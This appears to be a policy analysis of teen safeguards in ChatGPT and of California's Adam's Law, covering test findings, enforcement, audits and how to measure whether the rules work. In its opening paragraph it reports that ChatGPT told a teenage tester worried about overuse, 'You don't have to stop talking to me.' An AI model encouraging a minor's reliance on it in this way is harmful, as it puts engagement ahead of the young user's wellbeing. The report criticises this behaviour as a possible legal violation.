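ChatGPT did less well at discouraging attachment. Common Sense Media tested 168 prompts about growing up and relationships on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and the replies hardly changed after the launch. When a tester said friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it told her, "You don't have to stop talking to me", both before and after the launch. This reply would be a borderline case under California's rule on encouraging reliance, and a prosecutor would want to know how often ChatGPT gave similar replies.

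Common Sense Media's standards on follow-up questions need clarifying. In 2025 it criticised chatbots for ending replies with questions that kept teenagers talking. In 2026 it criticised ChatGPT because only 13% of its crisis replies contained a question, down from nearly all. The two criticisms are compatible, since asking "Are you safe right now?" serves a different purpose from offering to chat about something else. But a rule or test that only counted questions would treat both kinds of question the same.

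### The dispute over alerts and age checks

In the tests described earlier, testers played one of four teenagers in crisis for up to an hour on newly linked accounts, and no parental alerts were sent. One of these characters, a 14-year-old, asked directly for a plan to end her life. On two accounts that testers used for weeks, parents received four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after it came within an hour.

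Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager says. OpenAI says accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Common Sense Media then checked its accounts and found that only some had been linked that long, but it does not say how many.

Its comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks. A tester could check by linking a new account, waiting a day and then disclosing a crisis in the first conversation. The tester could then use another account for a month of homework before making the same disclosure.

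The test of age estimation has a similar weakness, because it may have ended too soon. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. In the prompts, they talked about middle school and said they were 13. OpenAI never moved these accounts into the teen version. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its software can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age and that it adds some protections in the meantime. Two weeks is still a long time for a 13-year-old to use a chatbot without the full safeguards.

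Rules should specify how quickly a safeguard must start working. Otherwise a company can answer a failed test by saying the testers should have waited longer.

The rules should also specify how to measure time. ChatGPT's break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in very long single chats. None appeared in three-hour sessions that testers split across several chats. If an operator applied California's one-hour session limit to each chat separately, a child could restart the hour by opening a new chat.

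OpenAI also disputes the finding on hotlines. It says its own, larger-scale data show that ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to users under 18 during the period. Both claims could be right if ChatGPT showed more hotlines overall, including to people who did not need them, but fewer in reply to the prompts that the psychiatrists had marked.

The assessment has other limits. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not explain the differences. Common Sense Media did not calculate how often its raters agreed. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies. Its rating was harsh, so there is little reason to suspect that the money softened it, but a regulator should not have to depend on testing funded partly by the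 companies it covers.

### How California will enforce Adam's Law

Most duties in Adam's Law take effect on 1 July 2027, so nobody can yet say how well they work. Public prosecutors can enforce all of them, but families can sue over only some.

| Duty | When it starts | Can a family sue if a violation harms a child? |
|---|---|---|
| Establish users' ages, or protect all users as children | Apparently 1 January 2027 | No |
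| Assess risks before release | 1 July 2027 | No |
| Crisis protocol, usage reminders, default settings, AI notice and measures against harmful replies | 1 July 2027 | Yes |
| Easy-to-find controls and a channel for outside reports | 1 July 2027 | No |
| Notify parents of known self-harm and keep records | 1 July 2027 | No |
| Limits on advertising and data use | 1 July 2027 | Only over unlawful advertising in a chat |
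| Independent audit | First due by 1 January 2029 | No |

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must evaluate how the chatbot could harm children, document its methods and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must explain why. A chatbot already on the market in July 2027 seems to need no assessment until its next substantial update. Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child", so an operator might leave out harms that mainly affect children who are already depressed.

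An outside auditor must check the operator's compliance every two years and before any substantial update that the operator's own assessment shows to be riskier. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an earlier version described annual audits. Operators that had less than $500 million in revenue the previous year are exempt until 2032. That probably exempts many makers of companion apps, although companion chatbots have generally done worse in tests than general-purpose ones.

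The auditor must describe the operator's policies, internal controls and tests, but the law does not say the auditor must test the chatbot. An operator could pass an audit even if no outsider had posed as a 14-year-old in trouble. A legislature copying the law should require auditors to run their own conversations on minors' accounts and report how often the chatbot fails.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes a companion measure, Assembly Bill 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct the audits the bill covers. The first child safety audits are due by the same date, so an operator that finishes its audit earlier could apparently use an unregistered auditor.

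Operators must send the Attorney General a summary of each audit and post a less detailed one online. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. The enacted text of Adam's Law requires neither a yearly public report nor access to anonymised audit data for researchers. An earlier version required both, according to a California Legislature analysis, and some descriptions of the law still mention a yearly public report from 2028. Parents will therefore rely mainly on summaries that the companies write.

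Operators must let outsiders report child safety incidents to them, and the Attorney General must open a complaints channel for consumers by 1 January 2028. Whyte wanted developers to report serious incidents, but operators do not have to pass the reports they receive to the state.

**Penalties and lawsuits.** Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company that negligently left push notifications on for 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million, while one that negligently mishandled a conversation with a suicidal child would owe at most $5,000 in penalties. Among public prosecutors, only the Attorney General can also ask a court to order the company to change its practices.

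A lawsuit by the family matters more in the second case. A child, or a parent acting for the child, can recover actual damages and legal fees and can ask for a court order of that kind. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. The family must also show that the violation caused the harm. Where the law requires only "reasonable measures", a test in which the same conversation went wrong in 40 of 100 runs would be much stronger evidence than a single transcript.

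### Company promises, the FTC and Congress

Voluntary commitments can take effect quickly. OpenAI introduced parental alerts almost two years before California's requirements begin. But a company decides what to promise, when to deliver it and whether to keep its word. According to Common Sense Media, OpenAI took more than four weeks to release some of the features it announced in August, and didn't tell parents when they went live.

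The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act without a new chatbot law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion-style chatbots and monitor their effects on children. The FTC issued the orders to gather information, and they are not accusations of lawbreaking.

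The FTC's power over deception suits products like ChatGPT for Teens, because OpenAI has published promises that a tester can check. However, that power also gives companies a reason to promise less or word their promises carefully. For example, OpenAI states in its help centre that Study Hours let a parent choose when new chats start in a tutoring mode, which is accurate even though a teenager can leave the mode by deleting one word. A state law can require the safeguard itself, whatever the company has said about it.

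Companies worry about having to follow different rules in each state. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told California that its auditing bills could add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reports. A chatbot company might likewise have to turn off its chatbot's memory for teenagers in one state, get a parent's consent in another and bar minors in a third.

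Senator Padilla answers in a California State Senate press release that California is "filling the regulatory void" left by the federal government. He has a point, since none of the federal chatbot bills described earlier appears to have become law. California also reduces the duplication by accepting a risk assessment or audit done under another law if its scope is substantially similar.

Congress could override state chatbot laws, but an executive order cannot do so by itself. Common Sense Media says on a campaign page that a White House order would prevent states from enacting AI safety laws for children. This overstates the order's effect, especially since the order exempted child safety.

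If Congress legislates, it can set a minimum that states may exceed or a single standard that replaces state rules. A single standard would be simpler for companies, but a minimum would be better at this stage because nobody knows which rules work, and comparing states with different rules is one of the few ways to find out.

### How to tell whether a rule works

The first official figures will probably be the counts of crisis referrals that operators must report under SB 243 starting in July 2027. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the state will post data from the reports online.

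Suppose an operator reports 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next. Its chatbot may have become better at recognising crises, or it may have twice as many users or more users in distress. The count could also have risen because the chatbot started showing a hotline to everyone who mentions ADHD, or because it was making people feel worse.

To show that a chatbot follows a crisis rule, a regulator needs independent tests that measure how often the chatbot fails to refer users who need a referral and how often it refers users who don't. Publishing both rates would stop an operator from improving one by making the other worse.

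To show that the rule helps anyone, researchers need to know what happened to users afterward. Operators can count taps on a helpline button, but only the helpline knows whether a conversation followed. The two could compare totals without exchanging names. Researchers could also survey the same young people over time to measure suicidal thoughts, self-harm and loneliness, and ask whom they talked to the last time they felt really low. They should also ask whether anyone had stopped confiding in a chatbot or moved to a less regulated one, since the figures could improve because the rule drove away the people it was meant to protect.

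Deaths are the most important outcome, but they are a poor measure of whether a single rule works. In a state where 100 minors die by suicide in a typical year, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 80 to 120. A rule that prevented ten of those deaths would be well worth having, but its effect would not be detectable in one year's figures.

Researchers also need a comparison group, because young people's mental health changes for many reasons. Suppose the share of teenagers who had talked to a person about a recent problem rose from 50% to 56% in California and from 50% to 54% in similar states without such a law. The best estimate of the law's effect would be 2 points, the difference between the two increases. With 1,000 teenagers in each group each year, about as many people as in the RAND survey, the margin of error would be around 6 points. Reducing it to 2 points would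 take about 10,000 in each group. Researchers would have to finish the first round of interviews before 1 July 2027.
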